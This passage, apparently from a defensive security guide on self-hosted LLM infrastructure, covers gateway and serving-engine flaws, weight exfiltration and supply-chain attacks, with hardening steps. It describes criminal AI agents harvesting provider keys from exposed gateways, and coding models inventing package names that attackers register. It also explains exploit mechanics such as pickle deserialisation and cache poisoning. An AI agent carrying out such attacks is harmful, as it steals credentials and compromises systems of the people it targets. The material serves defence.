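Even a strong master key did not protect LiteLLM's MCP endpoint, which connects models to outside tools, because separate code checked its callers. When a token failed the check, that code let the caller in anyway, because the token might have been meant for another service. Wiz confirmed the flaw on hundreds of public gateways and saw attackers exploit it against decoys. LiteLLM has fixed this flaw as well. How much an intruder could do depended on which tools the operator had made available to every key, so the firm should do this only for tools that reveal nothing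 sensitive and change nothing.

Firms don't have long to install such fixes. In 2026, attackers exploited another LiteLLM flaw within days of its disclosure; it gave access to the gateway's database. An operator who patches once a month would have been exposed for most of that month. Keeping strangers from reaching the gateway gives operators more time to patch.

In November 2026, Amazon's chief information security officer, CJ Moses, published *Amazon Threat Intelligence observes threat actors running cybercrime campaigns with ARTEX AI agents*. ARTEX is an open-source framework in which AI agents carry out penetration tests, which are simulated attacks meant to find weaknesses. From 3 October to 5 November, criminals' agents sent requests to Amazon's decoy model servers. The requests included the agents' working memory, so Amazon could read what the agents had been doing elsewhere.

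Digital Matters' *AI Agents Are Hunting Exposed AI Gateways for API Keys* (2026) gives more detail on Amazon's findings. In one campaign, AI agents searched the internet for gateways such as LiteLLM and One API and for chat tools such as Dify and Open WebUI. The agents extracted provider keys, tested them and added the working ones to a shared pool. The campaign then used those keys to pay for the models that ran the search. The records covered hundreds of targets, though not necessarily hundreds of successful thefts.

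Most of the methods were simple. The agents looked for unfinished installations that anyone could claim, management pages without a login, and default passwords, including LiteLLM's default master key. They also tried to make applications request credentials from the cloud metadata service. The operators ranked what they found and gave a low value to keys that had been public for over 30 days, presumably because others had already used or cancelled them.

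Other decoys suggest that a new gateway can attract malicious requests within hours. *What we learned running an LLM Honeypot network* (Lenhard, 2026) describes 14 decoys that imitated misconfigured LiteLLM, vLLM and Ollama servers. The first malicious request arrived within five hours. Over four weeks the decoys received 426,832 requests from 11,312 addresses, but only about 6% of the addresses sent requests for a model to generate anything. Roughly three quarters of the requests only took inventory, for example by checking which models were available. eSecurity Planet's *Wiz Finds Active LiteLLM and MCP Attacks Targeting AI Infrastructure* (2026) reports more damaging behaviour on Wiz's decoys, including credential theft and cryptocurrency mining.

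Attempts to attack AI systems seem to be increasing. Boero (2026), in *Un agent IA a tenté de pirater un faux serveur d'AWS* ("An AI agent tried to hack a fake AWS server"), reports that Amazon's decoys recorded about 800% more of them in six months. These counts reflect attackers' interest rather than their success, since owners make decoys easy to find. The FBI's *Threat Overview of ARTEX Autonomous Penetration Testing Framework* (2026), which has evidence from real victims, reports that some intrusions went from choosing a target to privileged access in under three hours.

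The example firm should put its gateway on a private network and require a login for every page and endpoint. If customers must reach the gateway from outside, the firm can expose just the path that accepts model requests and keep the administration pages private. It should replace the default master key before the gateway first starts. If the gateway was ever public with a default key, the firm must assume that somebody copied the provider keys, and must replace those too.

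### Why engines need isolation on an internal network

Operators often leave serving engines less protected than gateways because only internal programs are supposed to call them. Large models need several processes, often on several machines, that constantly exchange data. Developers wanted this exchange to be fast and tended to assume that every machine on the network could be trusted.

Many of the resulting flaws involve deserialisation, in which a program converts received bytes back into data structures. Python's usual format for this, pickle, can contain instructions that run during the conversion. A worker process that accepts pickle data from the network therefore lets anyone who can connect to it run code on it.

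vLLM had a flaw of this kind in 2025. Its connection to Mooncake, a system for moving cached data between machines, accepted pickle data on every network interface. Later that year the company Oligo Security reported that developers had copied the same unsafe pattern between several engines, among them vLLM, SGLang and NVIDIA's TensorRT-LLM. In September 2026 another engine, LightLLM, received a critical entry for unsafe deserialisation, OffSeq's *CVE-2026-90919* (2026).

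LMCache, an add-on that stores and shares vLLM's intermediate results, had a similar problem in October. An attacker could run code without logging in if the operator had made its multiprocess server reachable from other machines, according to The Hacker News' *Unpatched Critical LMCache Flaw Lets Unauthenticated Attackers Run Code Remotely* (2026). No fix existed when that article came out. OffSeq's *LMCache* (2026) lists versions before 0.5.6 as affected, so 0.5.6 presumably fixes the flaw.

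Memory errors can also expose serving engines to attack. llama.cpp, a popular engine for running models on ordinary computers, has an optional server that divides work between machines. Faisal (2026), in *Critical llama.cpp Flaw Lets Attackers Run Code on AI Servers*, reports that a malformed request could make this server write to memory it should not access. In August 2025, Wiz disclosed a chain of flaws in NVIDIA's Triton. An error message revealed the name of an internal memory area, which an outsider could use to interfere with that area and eventually take over the server.

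Other flaws only stop the service. *vLLM Patches Unauth Memory DoS in 0.25.0* (Ferris, 2026) describes one that let callers without a key exhaust the engine's memory through its support for a family of image models.

| Software | What an attacker could do | Fixed in |
|---|---|---|
| vLLM with Mooncake | Run code | 0.8.5 |
| Triton | Run code | 25.07 |
| Ray | Run code, including through a developer's browser | 2.52.0 |
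| vLLM with Nemotron-VL models | Exhaust memory | 0.25.0 |
| LMCache | Run code | 0.5.6 |
| llama.cpp's multi-machine server | Crash the server or run code | Build b12658 |

The Ray flaw shows why it is risky to trust an internal network. Ray is a framework for running Python programs across many machines, and vLLM can use it for large models. SC Media's *Critical vulnerability in Ray framework allows remote code execution* (2026) explains that a malicious website or advertisement could send commands through a developer's browser to Ray on the same computer or neighbouring machines. The attacker did not need direct access to the network because the developer's browser already had it. In August 2026 CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, confirmed that attackers were using the flaw and gave federal agencies three days to fix it.

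For the example firm, isolation means that only the gateway may connect to the engine's request port, and only the engine's own machines may connect to the ports they use among themselves. Developers' laptops should not connect directly to any of these ports. The firm also needs to check which address each port listens on, since a port that listens only on the local machine is unreachable from other machines even if someone forgets a firewall rule. The firm still has to install updates, because an attacker who takes over the gateway can send the engine anything the gateway can.

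Network rules do not separate customers who share one engine. Zhou and colleagues cite attacks in which one customer infers another's prompts from how quickly the engine answers, because a prompt that is partly in the cache takes less time. Where a separate engine for each customer is too expensive, giving each customer a separate cache prevents this but makes the engine somewhat slower.

### Lessons from shared AI platforms in 2024

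Platforms that run models uploaded by strangers faced these problems earlier and more severely. In 2024, Wiz researchers uploaded a model to Hugging Face that ran code when the platform loaded it. From inside the pod running the model, they obtained the machine's credentials from the cloud metadata service and used them to explore the Kubernetes cluster, where they may have been able to reach other customers' models. Hugging Face fixed the problems.

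At Replicate, Wiz also started with a malicious model. The model's container shared a network with a process connected to a central job queue, and the researchers found they could insert commands into that connection. Trend Micro's *AI in the Crosshairs* says that the flaw could have let attackers view or alter sensitive information and that Replicate has fixed it.

Wiz found a third case at SAP AI Core, a service for training and running models. Its outbound rules exempted the network proxy's user account, and the researchers' container could run as that user. SAP fixed this too. A rule that a container enforces on itself is weak if the attacker controls the container, so the example firm should apply its outbound rules on the machine or the network.

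All three companies fixed the specific faults, and there is no sign that anyone exploited them against customers. The design choices behind those faults are still common in private clusters. A firm that loads a model with `--trust-remote-code` lets outside code run in a pod much as those platforms did, but often with fewer people monitoring it.

### Who may read the model weights

Because the example firm serves a public model, its main concern is tampering. Its engine needs to read the weights but not write them. Only one job should be able to add new versions to the storage volume, and no staff member needs permanent write access.

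If the firm later fine-tunes the model on private data, it should restrict read access as well. Storage settings are a common weakness. The Cloud Security Alliance cites a 2025 finding from the security company Tenable that 14% of organisations using Bedrock had at least one storage bucket for AI training on which they had not explicitly blocked public access.

The large size of model weights helps defenders because it slows copying. A model with 70 billion parameters at two bytes each occupies 140 GB. An attacker who can send data out at rate r needs time S/r to copy a file of size S. Attackers can shorten this time by compressing the weights to about half a byte per parameter, or 35 GB, with some loss of quality.

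| Outbound limit | Time to copy 140 GB | Time to copy 35 GB |
|---|---|---|
| 10 Gbit/s | 2 minutes | 28 seconds |
| 1 Gbit/s | 19 minutes | 5 minutes |
| 100 Mbit/s | 3 hours | 47 minutes |
| 10 Mbit/s | 31 hours | 8 hours |
| 1 Mbit/s | 13 days | 3 days |

A text service can work with a low limit on outbound traffic. An engine that generates 1,000 tokens (pieces of words) a second, each in a 250-byte message, sends about 2 Mbit/s. A limit of 10 Mbit/s would leave room for busy periods, and a thief would still need most of a working day to copy even the compressed model. The delay is useful only if someone notices the extra traffic in that time. The limit also has to cover every route out, including backups and connections to other storage.

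Bandwidth limits would not stop every kind of theft. Zhou and colleagues list attacks that extract proprietary weights through ordinary API requests, and an insider might carry the weights out on a disk.

For developers of the most capable models, the usual reference is *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the research organisation RAND. It defines five security levels by the attackers a system should be able to stop. SL1 covers amateurs, SL2 covers professionals who look for easy targets, and SL3 covers organised criminals and insiders. SL4 covers routine operations by the most capable state agencies, and SL5 covers the operations those agencies care about most. RAND considered SL5 out of reach at the time without government help. The example firm would do well to reach SL2.

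Anthropic said in May 2025 that it had adopted over 100 security controls for its strongest model, including limits on outbound bandwidth from the systems that hold the weights and a requirement that two people approve access to the weights. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* refers to RAND's security levels when it recommends how well to protect models with dangerous capabilities. These are the companies' own descriptions, and they leave out details that an outsider would need to judge how well the controls work.

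### The cost of tight permissions

Extra checks on machines add little delay. AWS estimates that putting an authenticating gateway and a small function in front of an AI agent adds 10 to 50 milliseconds, while the model itself takes several seconds. Most of the burden falls on the people who have to work out what access each program needs. They may not notice a missing permission until a rarely used feature fails.

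The firm can reduce that risk by trimming from records instead of guesses.

1. Log every permission that an identity uses, for long enough to include its rarest job.
2. Write a new policy from the log, and add actions that matter only in a crisis, such as restoring a backup.
3. Apply the new policy in a test environment, then to one copy of the program.
4. Watch for denied requests, and keep the old policy ready for a quick return.
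5. Delete the old policy after a set date, so that it does not become permanent.

The log may include requests from an attacker or from obsolete code, so someone who knows the program should review the new policy before the firm applies it.

It is uncertain how much limiting access reduces break-ins. The Cloud Security Alliance quotes a 2025 IBM report in which 97% of AI-related breaches occurred at organisations without proper AI access controls. Judging the controls' effect from that figure also requires knowing what share of all organisations lacked them. If 95% did, the controls made little difference. Individual intrusions are better evidence because, in several of them, investigators can identify the permission that let the attacker continue.

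Tight permissions can also slow emergency responses. In October, malicious LiteLLM images stayed on Docker Hub until the company woke the people who could remove them. If more staff had held that access permanently, the images might have come down sooner, but an attacker would have had more accounts to steal.

The usual compromise is an emergency account with wide permissions that nobody uses for daily work. The firm can keep its password and a physical security key in two sealed places, and alert several people whenever anybody logs in. The account must not depend on the firm's normal login service, because that service may have failed. Two people should be able to open the account at any hour, and the firm should time them doing so every few months. After each use, the firm should change the password and review what was done with the account.

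For smaller problems, an engineer can request extra rights that expire automatically. If the approver does not answer within five minutes, the firm might let the engineer proceed anyway and alert the whole team. This gives up some protection against someone who has stolen the engineer's session, so it suits permission to restart a database better than permission to read provider keys. The engine and the gateway rarely need such exceptions because their work hardly changes from day to day. The firm can therefore trim their permissions first, which makes fewer people wait than starting with staff.

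## Choosing, pinning and updating dependencies

Tight permissions limit the damage malicious code can do, but a firm can also reduce its chance of installing such code. The main defence is pinning, which means fixing a dependency to one exact version or, more strongly, to the hash of its content. The firm then changes its pins only after a waiting period and a review. PyPI's incident report on LiteLLM and Telnyx estimates that 40% to 50% of LiteLLM installations during the March attack took the newest version because nobody had specified a version. PyPI counted more than 119,000 downloads of the malicious releases.

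### The procedure

1. List every package the program installs, including transitive dependencies. For Python, `uv tree` prints them and shows which package brought in each one. Do this in a clean environment, because a developer's laptop usually contains leftovers.
2. Remove the packages the program does not use, and keep test tools out of the production image. Removing one direct dependency often removes several transitive ones.
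3. Record the exact version and hash of every remaining package in a lock file, and make the build install only from that file.
4. Make every installer download from a private mirror, a server that passes on or stores packages from public registries.
5. Refuse releases younger than a set age, such as seven days.
6. Let a tool such as GitHub's Dependabot propose updates, and have a person review each change to the lock file.

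Updating pins matters because an old pin could have kept the example firm on a vLLM release that let callers in without a key. Updates also need a regular time, such as one morning a week.

### A locked package and a locked image

PyPI recommends `uv lock`, `pip-compile --generate-hashes` or pipenv for making lock files. It warns that `pip freeze`, which many developers use instead, records versions without hashes. An entry with a hash looks like this, with a placeholder for the hash itself:

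```text
litellm==1.106.2 \
    --hash=sha256:<hash of the approved file>
```

This was the newest safe version at the time of the October attack, according to Wiz researchers quoted in *LiteLLM hit by second supply chain attack this year* (Markovic, 2026). The command `pip install --require-hashes -r requirements.txt` stops if a file does not match its hash or if any package lacks one. A release may include separate files for Linux, macOS and Windows, so one entry can list several hashes.

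Pinning only a version number gives less protection because PyPI lets a project add files to an existing release. An attacker with a stolen publishing token could add a malicious file to a trusted version, and `pip` might choose it over the original. SC Media's *GitHub and PyPI implement new security measures against supply-chain attacks* (2026) reports that PyPI now rejects new files for releases more than 14 days old, and that no confirmed attack on PyPI had used this method. Version pins are still vulnerable for newer releases.

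A container image needs the same treatment. The first line of the file that builds the firm's serving image could be:

```dockerfile
FROM vllm/vllm-openai:v0.25.0@sha256:<digest of the approved image>
```

A digest is the hash that identifies an image. When a reference includes both a tag and a digest, Docker uses the digest and ignores the tag, which is there only so that people can see the version.

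| Control | What it stops | What it lets through |
|---|---|---|
| Exact version | A new malicious release | A file that somebody adds to the same version |
| Exact version and hash | Any file other than the approved one | Malware in the approved file |
| Image digest | A tag that somebody moves to another image | Packages that later build steps download |
| Age limit | Malware that somebody removes before the limit expires | Malware that stays hidden for longer |
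| Mirror with a list of approved packages | Packages that nobody has approved | A bad package that somebody approves |

To test the lock file, a developer can change one character of a hash on a test branch and check that the build fails.

### How a malicious package gets to run

Some JavaScript packages include scripts that run during installation. The Shai-Hulud worms used these scripts, according to Semgrep's *Your Window of Exposure is the Attacker's Window of Opportunity*. Since July 2026, version 12 of npm's installer has skipped them unless the project has approved the package, according to Trent (2026) in *npm, PyPI, and Registry Changes You Should Actually Use in 2026*.

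Python packages come as wheels, which are prebuilt archives that `pip` only unpacks, or as source distributions, which have to be built first. The build can run any code in the package. The option `--only-binary :all:` stops `pip` from using source distributions. Some legitimate packages are available only as source, so the firm would have to build those in a separate job that holds no secrets.

Malicious code can also run when a program imports the package. The first of the two March releases of LiteLLM worked this way. Semgrep points out that blocking install scripts does not stop code that runs later.

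A package can also use a `.pth` file to run code every time Python starts, as happened in both LiteLLM attacks. The `.pth` file in the October release contained only `import cook`, which loaded the credential stealer from a second file. A wheel can contain a `.pth` file, so refusing source distributions would not have stopped this attack.

Mozilla.ai's *Hardening Your LLM Dependency Supply Chain* recommends searching for `.pth` files that contain executable code, but the command it gives starts Python to locate the package folder, which would launch the malware on an infected machine. Searching the folder by its path is safer, as is starting Python with `-S`, which skips both `.pth` files and `sitecustomize.py`. A match does not prove an infection, because some ordinary packages use `.pth` files too.

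Mozilla.ai also suggests comparing a package with its public source code. This would have exposed the October release. Singh found three files in the wheels that were not in the GitHub repository, and one line added to the build settings to include them. A reviewer can download the wheel without installing it, unpack it with an ordinary archive tool and compare the file lists. Mozilla.ai concedes that some of its suggestions do not scale to hundreds of dependencies. The example firm could limit the comparison to its gateway and the few other packages that handle secrets.

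### Private names on public registries

A package installer can also fetch the wrong package. Suppose the firm keeps an internal package called `assistant-tools` in a private registry. If developers add that registry with `pip`'s `--extra-index-url` option, `pip` searches both the private registry and PyPI and normally takes the highest version it finds. In an attack known as dependency confusion, a stranger can then register `assistant-tools` on PyPI with a very high version number and get code onto the firm's machines.

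In December 2022, the nightly test builds of PyTorch, a widely used machine-learning library, depended on a package called `torchtriton`, which the project hosted on its own registry. Somebody registered a malicious package under the same name on PyPI, and people who installed the Linux nightly build with `pip` between 25 and 30 December got that package instead. It collected environment variables, SSH keys and up to 1,000 other files from the user's home folder, and sent them out through DNS lookups.

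PyTorch's maintainers reported that the program ran only when somebody imported the `triton` package, which PyTorch did not do by default. They renamed the dependency to `pytorch-triton` and registered a placeholder on PyPI. The stable version of PyTorch was not affected.

The example firm can prevent this by using `--index-url` to point `pip` only at its private mirror. The mirror should serve internal names only from the private registry, even if PyPI offers a higher version. Registering the internal names on PyPI adds some protection for laptops that bypass the mirror. A lock file with hashes also helps, but only if the developer who created it got the right package. To test the mirror, the firm can publish a harmless package on PyPI under one of its internal names, with a high version number, and check that no build installs it.

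### Package names that coding models invent

Coding models sometimes recommend packages that do not exist. An attacker can register a package under a name that models often invent and wait for somebody to install it.

*We Have a Package for You!* (Spracklen et al., 2025) is the largest well-known measurement of how often models recommend packages that do not exist. Across 576,000 samples of Python and JavaScript code written by 16 models, 19.7% of the recommended packages were invented. The average was about 5% for commercial models and 22% for open ones. When the researchers repeated a set of prompts that had produced invented names, 43% of those names came back in all ten repetitions, which makes it easier for an attacker to choose one.

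These figures are out of date because the models were from 2024 or earlier, and current ones probably invent fewer names. But agents can now run the install command themselves, so a person may never see the name. The firm can measure its own rate by counting requests in the mirror's log for packages that do not exist, whose names an attacker could register.

An earlier experiment showed that people install such packages. In 2023 the security researcher Bar Lanyado noticed that models kept recommending a Python package called `huggingface-cli`, but no package had that name. He uploaded an empty package under the name, and it received more than 30,000 downloads in three months.

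An age limit gives less protection against a malicious new package than against a hijacked one. PyPI receives 700 to 800 new projects a day, and a malicious one with few users may go unnoticed for longer. An attacker can also register a name and wait until the package is old enough. A better approach is to let agents install only what is already in the lock file and have a person approve each new name.

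### Setting an age limit

Most package tools now let users set a minimum age for the releases they install, often called a cooldown. Nesbitt (2026), in *package managers need to cool down*, counts at least 14 names for the setting. The table shows how to set a seven-day cooldown in four common tools.

| Tool | Setting | Oldest version that accepts it |
|---|---|---|
| pip | `uploaded-prior-to = P7D` | 26.1 |
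| uv | `exclude-newer = "P7D"` | 0.9.17 |
| npm | `min-release-age=7` | 11.10.0 |
| pnpm | `minimumReleaseAge: 10080` | 10.16 |

pnpm, another JavaScript installer, counts the limit in minutes, so a developer who writes `7`, meaning days, gets a limit of seven minutes. Other mistakes are as easy to miss. Tanaka, Tsuchida and colleagues (2026), in *An Exploratory Study of Dependabot Cooldown Adoption in Open-Source GitHub Projects*, found a popular repository that had written `default` instead of `default-days`, so its limit delayed nothing. Nesbitt's *Package Manager Trends* (2026) mentions that an old version of pnpm ignored the setting during the Nx compromise. Version 12 of both npm and pnpm reports an error for any setting it does not recognise.

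Some age limits also have exceptions. Since version 11, pnpm has had a one-day limit by default, but it accepts a younger release if no older one fits the request. Dependabot judges GitHub Actions, the ready-made pipeline steps, by the date of the underlying commit, so a version published yesterday from a 100-day-old commit passes a seven-day limit.

The firm can set the minimum package age on each machine, but setting it on the mirror covers every machine that has to use the mirror. *Nothing Installs at Our Company Until It's a Week Old* (Jurković, 2026) describes a proxy that holds back new npm and PyPI releases for seven days. It refused 71 downloads in its first twelve days, about six a day, and the ones Jurković checked were ordinary releases of popular tools. These refusals are a minor inconvenience if developers can use the previous version. The firm should also block direct connections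 to the public registries and test the limit by requesting a package released that day.

### How pinning and waiting change the odds

Suppose a malicious release is available for w hours, and a build that runs once a day at a random time always takes the newest version. The chance that the build installs it is w/24. If n such builds run independently, the chance that at least one installs it is 1 − (1 − w/24)ⁿ.

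LiteLLM 1.107.0 was on PyPI for about 104 minutes, from 11:39 to 13:23 UTC on 21 October. The table gives the chance of installing that version for different numbers of unpinned builds.

| Unpinned daily builds | Chance that at least one installs 1.107.0 |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0% |
| 1 | 7.2% |
| 5 | 31% |
| 20 | 78% |
| 100 | 99.9% |

A company with 100 such builds was almost certain to install the malware. If it had pinned 95 of them, the other five would still have given it a 31% chance of doing so, so the last few unpinned builds are worth finding.

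Real builds are not independent. All 100 would install this release if they started at noon UTC, but none would if they started at midnight. The formula also leaves out package caches, which can keep a build on an older version or continue to supply a malicious one after PyPI has removed it.

Pinning protects a build until somebody updates the pins. Suppose a bot updates each of the 100 projects' lock files to the newest releases once a week, at a random time. A particular project has about a 1% chance of updating during the 104 minutes, but there is about a 65% chance that at least one of the 100 will. If the bot merges its own updates, the next build installs the malware, and later builds try to install the same version until somebody changes the lock file.

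A seven-day limit closes this gap. Under it, the bot could not have chosen 1.107.0 until 28 October, almost a week after PyPI had removed it. If the limit had applied to every build and update, the chance would have been zero.

### How quickly people find malicious releases

A minimum age for new releases works only if somebody finds the malware before the release reaches that age. In 2025, the developer William Woodruff examined ten supply-chain attacks and found that eight had less than a week to do damage. Another, the backdoor in the compression tool XZ Utils, went unnoticed for about five weeks in 2024.

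*A Difference Without a Distinction* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) reconstructs 12 attacks that used stolen credentials and involved 41 malicious releases on npm and PyPI. The releases were online for a median of 3.1 hours. A strict one-day minimum age for new releases would have kept out 36 of them, and a seven-day minimum would have kept out 40. The remaining release has no known removal time. None of the other 40 stayed online longer than 2.5 days, so a three-day minimum would have worked as well as a seven-day one in this sample.

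Three cases from 2025 and 2026 fit this pattern. According to Datadog Security Labs, researchers found the malicious Axios releases after about three hours, and the packages from the s1ngularity attack were live for about four. PyPI quarantined the malicious release of telnyx, another victim of the March campaign, after 3 hours 42 minutes.

PyPI reports that LiteLLM's March releases were available for 2 hours 32 minutes before being quarantined, while LiteLLM reported 40 minutes. PyPI's figure is probably right, although precise times support the shorter estimate. PyPI carried out the quarantine itself. It also counted 119,000 downloads, whereas by its figures LiteLLM's usual traffic of about 1,700 installations a minute would produce only 68,000 in 40 minutes.

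These figures cover only attacks that somebody noticed, so they make detection look faster than it is. Datadog also expects patient attackers to delay their malware until common age limits have passed. A week is therefore a reasonable choice, even though three days would have been enough for most known cases. Tanaka and colleagues found that 64.3% of the Dependabot configurations with a general delay used seven days.

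### The dispute over age limits

Critics argue that age limits hold back security fixes. LiteLLM (2026) warned that attackers with AI agents can use a public patch to develop an attack before users have upgraded, when it announced its private registry. A week's wait would have been too long for the LiteLLM database flaw, which attackers exploited within days.

Firms usually exempt urgent fixes from the waiting period for new releases. Dependabot has applied a three-day wait by default since July 2026, but GitHub's *Dependabot version updates introduce default package cooldown* (2026) says that security updates still open immediately. The exemption should depend on a published advisory about the version the firm is using. If labelling a release as a security fix were enough to skip the wait, attackers would label their releases that way. Some fixes never get an advisory, so the firm will receive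 them late unless someone notices them.

In *Dependency cooldowns turn you into a free-rider*, Paterson (2026) raises a different objection, that people who wait rely on others to get hacked first. Brockmeier (2026) reports Woodruff's reply in *Dependency-cooldown discussions warm up*. Woodruff says that people who wait rely mostly on security companies, which are paid to find malware quickly and scan releases whether or not anyone installs them.

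Each of the two LiteLLM attacks supports a different side. In March the malware was discovered because it crashed a user's machine, and PyPI received its first report 79 minutes after the upload. In October a security company reported the release after 27 minutes. Figures from the scanning company PkgRadar also support Woodruff's position. Its *Detection lead time vs. public advisories* covers 4,257 malicious releases that both the company's scanner and a public advisory identified over 90 days. The scanner flagged 94.8% of them first, a median of five hours before the advisory. PkgRadar sells the scanning service, and the figure leaves out malware that its scanner missed.

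Paterson would prefer registries to hold every new release for a few days before distributing it. Scanners could examine the release in that time, and maintainers would get a warning about releases they had not made. The delay would also protect a developer who types `pip install litellm` outside any project, where no project's age limit applies. Woodruff agrees that this would be better, but thinks developers would be reluctant to give up instant publication. PyPI had announced no plans for such a delay when Brockmeier wrote in April.

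An individual firm cannot create that queue, so it has to choose between waiting and taking new releases immediately. For the example firm, waiting seven days seems clearly better, with an exemption for releases that address published advisories. The firm should also assign one person to check for urgent fixes to the gateway and the serving engine, since attackers look for flaws in those two first.

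### Bills of materials

After an attack on a package, a firm has to find out where it used that package. Neely (2026), in *The plumbing is now the target (LiteLLM)*, asks whether anyone in a typical company could list the affected systems and the keys that need changing. A software bill of materials (SBOM) answers the first part. It is a machine-readable list of a program's components, normally with each one's version, supplier and identifier, and often its hash and licence. It also records which component depends on which. SPDX and CycloneDX are the two main formats. A CycloneDX entry for the October release might contain:

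```json
{
  "type": "library",
  "name": "litellm",
  "version": "1.107.0",
  "purl": "pkg:pypi/litellm@1.107.0"
}
```

The last field is a standard identifier, which makes it easy to search thousands of lists for one release.

An AI bill of materials also covers models, and can record each model's name and version, the hashes of its files, the model it was fine-tuned from, its training data and its licence. Both formats have fields for these details. The example firm can fill in the file hashes itself, but it depends on the model's publisher to disclose the training data.

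The firm should generate a list for every image it builds and store it with the image's digest. When a malicious release is discovered, staff search the lists for its identifier, look up where and when the matching images ran, and use the inventory of secrets to decide which keys to replace. They need the old lists too, because a daily rebuild may have replaced an infected image the next morning. Alerts can speed up the search. GitHub now matches projects' dependencies against known malicious packages in eight package ecosystems, according to OpenSSF's *Case Study* (2026).

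A bill of materials does not detect malware, so it lists a hijacked package as an ordinary component. It also covers only the software in the finished product. Trivy ran in LiteLLM's pipeline in March without being part of LiteLLM, so a list of LiteLLM's components would not have included it. Packages on developers' laptops are missing for the same reason. The private mirror's download log can fill much of this gap if it records which machine downloaded which version, and when.

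## Protecting the build and release pipeline

At the example firm, even pinned packages usually execute on the runner before they reach users. A job that installs outside packages may also have permission to publish the client library or change the cluster. If an attacker gets code into a job that can publish, they can upload a malicious release without breaking into PyPI, because PyPI accepts whatever the pipeline uploads.

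GitHub (2026) noted in its March security plans that attackers were targeting build automation as well as the software it produces. Datadog's *The case for GitHub Actions security after recent supply chain attacks* (2026) gives two examples besides TeamPCP's attack on Trivy. In one, attackers got the pipeline of Nx, a JavaScript build tool, to run code proposed by an outsider. In the other, an AI-powered campaign called hackerbot-claw exploited pipelines that handled outside text unsafely, and ran code in more than half of the repositories it targeted.

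### The hardening steps

These steps use the terms of GitHub Actions, GitHub's pipeline service, but other services have equivalents.

1. Separate test jobs from release jobs. Tests run code from many sources, so they should have no secrets and no right to publish.
2. Make tokens read-only by default. GitHub gives each job a temporary token for the repository, and few jobs need to write with it.
3. Fix every third-party action to the full hash of a commit. The attack on Trivy's version tags in March showed why a tag is not enough.
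4. Give each job a fresh runner and destroy it afterwards.
5. Keep shared caches out of release jobs. A cache is a stored copy of downloaded packages that later jobs reuse to save time.
6. Publish by workload identity, and delete every stored publishing token.
7. Have a second person approve each release with a hardware key, a physical device that the person must touch to log in.

A release workflow for the firm's client library might look like this, with placeholders for the hashes:

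```yaml
permissions:
  contents: read

jobs:
  build:
    runs-on: ubuntu-latest
    steps:
      - uses: actions/checkout@<commit hash>
      - run: pip install --require-hashes -r build-requirements.txt
      - run: python -m build --no-isolation
      - uses: actions/upload-artifact@<commit hash>
        with:
          name: dist
          path: dist/

  publish:
    needs: build
    runs-on: ubuntu-latest
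    environment: release
    permissions:
      id-token: write
    steps:
      - uses: actions/download-artifact@<commit hash>
        with:
          name: dist
          path: dist/
      - uses: pypa/gh-action-pypi-publish@<commit hash>
```

The build job installs packages, so it may run malicious code, but it can't request an identity token. The publish job can request one, but it runs only two actions. `release` is a GitHub environment, a named set of rules that a job must satisfy before it starts. The firm can set it to require approval.

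Separating the build job from the publish job protects the right to publish but not the contents of the package. Malware in the build job could add a file to the package, and the publish job would then upload it. The build job therefore also needs pinned packages and must not use a shared cache.

### Ultralytics: a shared cache and a leftover token

In December 2024, attackers published four malicious versions of Ultralytics, a Python image-recognition library with almost 60 million downloads. The malware mined cryptocurrency. According to Schneier on Security's *Ultralytics Supply-Chain Attack*, the attackers exploited a previously reported weakness. The pipeline inserted text from a pull request into a command, so a stranger could submit commands for the runner to execute.

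The attackers used this access to poison the build cache. PyPI's *Supply-chain attack analysis* (2024) explains that the release job then restored the cache and built the malware into the package. The times come from Snyk's *Ultralytics AI Pwn Request Supply Chain Attack* (2024).

| Version | Published (UTC) | Available for | Route |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8.3.41 | 4 December, 20:51 | About 12 hours | Official pipeline, with a poisoned cache |
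| 8.3.42 | 5 December, 12:47 | One hour | Official pipeline, with a poisoned cache |
| 8.3.45 | 7 December, 01:41 | About 8 hours | Direct upload with a stored token |
| 8.3.46 | 7 December | Not stated | Direct upload with a stored token |

The pipeline published Ultralytics 8.3.42, which still contained malware, three and a half hours after 8.3.41 was removed. Gooding (2024) reports in *Ultralytics PyPI Package Compromised Through GitHub Actions Cache Poisoning* that users had noticed differences between the published code and the code on GitHub, and their processors running at 100%.

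Ultralytics already used Trusted Publishing, but its pipeline could still read an old PyPI token that nobody had revoked. PyPI thinks the token may have predated the project's switch to Trusted Publishing. The attackers used it to publish the last two malicious versions, so revoking it would have prevented those releases.

Gooding (2024), in *PyPI on Ultralytics Supply Chain Attack*, rejects as unfounded Ultralytics' claim that the attack bypassed PyPI's provenance signing, and PyPI's records support her. The records correctly showed that the official pipeline had published the first two malicious versions, so investigators knew to look for a fault in the source or the build. The last two versions had no such records, which suggested a stolen token.

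### PyTorch: runners that kept their files between jobs

Like a cache, a runner can carry an attack from one job to the next. GitHub's own runners are new virtual machines for every job, but organisations can also connect their own machines, called self-hosted runners. AI projects often do this because their tests need GPUs.

In January 2024, researchers John Stawinski and Adnan Khan described an attack they had tried on PyTorch the year before. PyTorch reused some of its self-hosted runners across jobs. GitHub's default setting required a maintainer's approval only for pull requests from first-time contributors, so the researchers first got a small correction accepted. Their next pull request ran without approval and installed a program that stayed on the runner after the job finished.

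From there they could collect tokens from later jobs, including credentials for PyTorch's releases. They reported the problem to Meta, where PyTorch began, and published nothing malicious.

If the example firm tests its model on its own GPU machines, it should start a new virtual machine or container for each job and delete it afterwards. It should never run pull requests from strangers on those machines. Deleting a container is weaker protection than deleting a virtual machine, because malware that escapes from the container can stay on the host.

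### TanStack: theft of a job's identity token

The May 2026 attack on TanStack combined a poisoned cache with the theft of an identity token. According to TanStack's own account, written by Tanner Linsley and available as traeai's *Postmortem*, the attacker needed three weaknesses.

The first was a TanStack workflow that measured the size of each proposed change. It started on `pull_request_target`, a trigger that runs a workflow with the main repository's permissions even when the pull request comes from a stranger's fork. This is safe for adding a label, but TanStack's workflow built the stranger's code. The trigger also skips the approval that maintainers must ordinarily give before a newcomer's tests run.

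The workflow's author had seen the danger and given the job a read-only token. But GitHub's cache used a separate internal token that this setting did not affect, so the job could still write to the cache that the release job would later read.

The release job also had permission to request an identity token for publishing to npm. After the job restored the poisoned cache, the malware searched the runner's memory for that token and used it to upload packages directly. The job's real publishing step never ran because the malware had made the tests fail.

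| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 10 May, 17:16 | The attacker creates a fork under a different name, which hides it from searches |
| 11 May, 10:49 | The attacker opens a pull request, and two workflows start without approval |
| 11:11 | The attacker adds the malicious code, and a workflow builds it |
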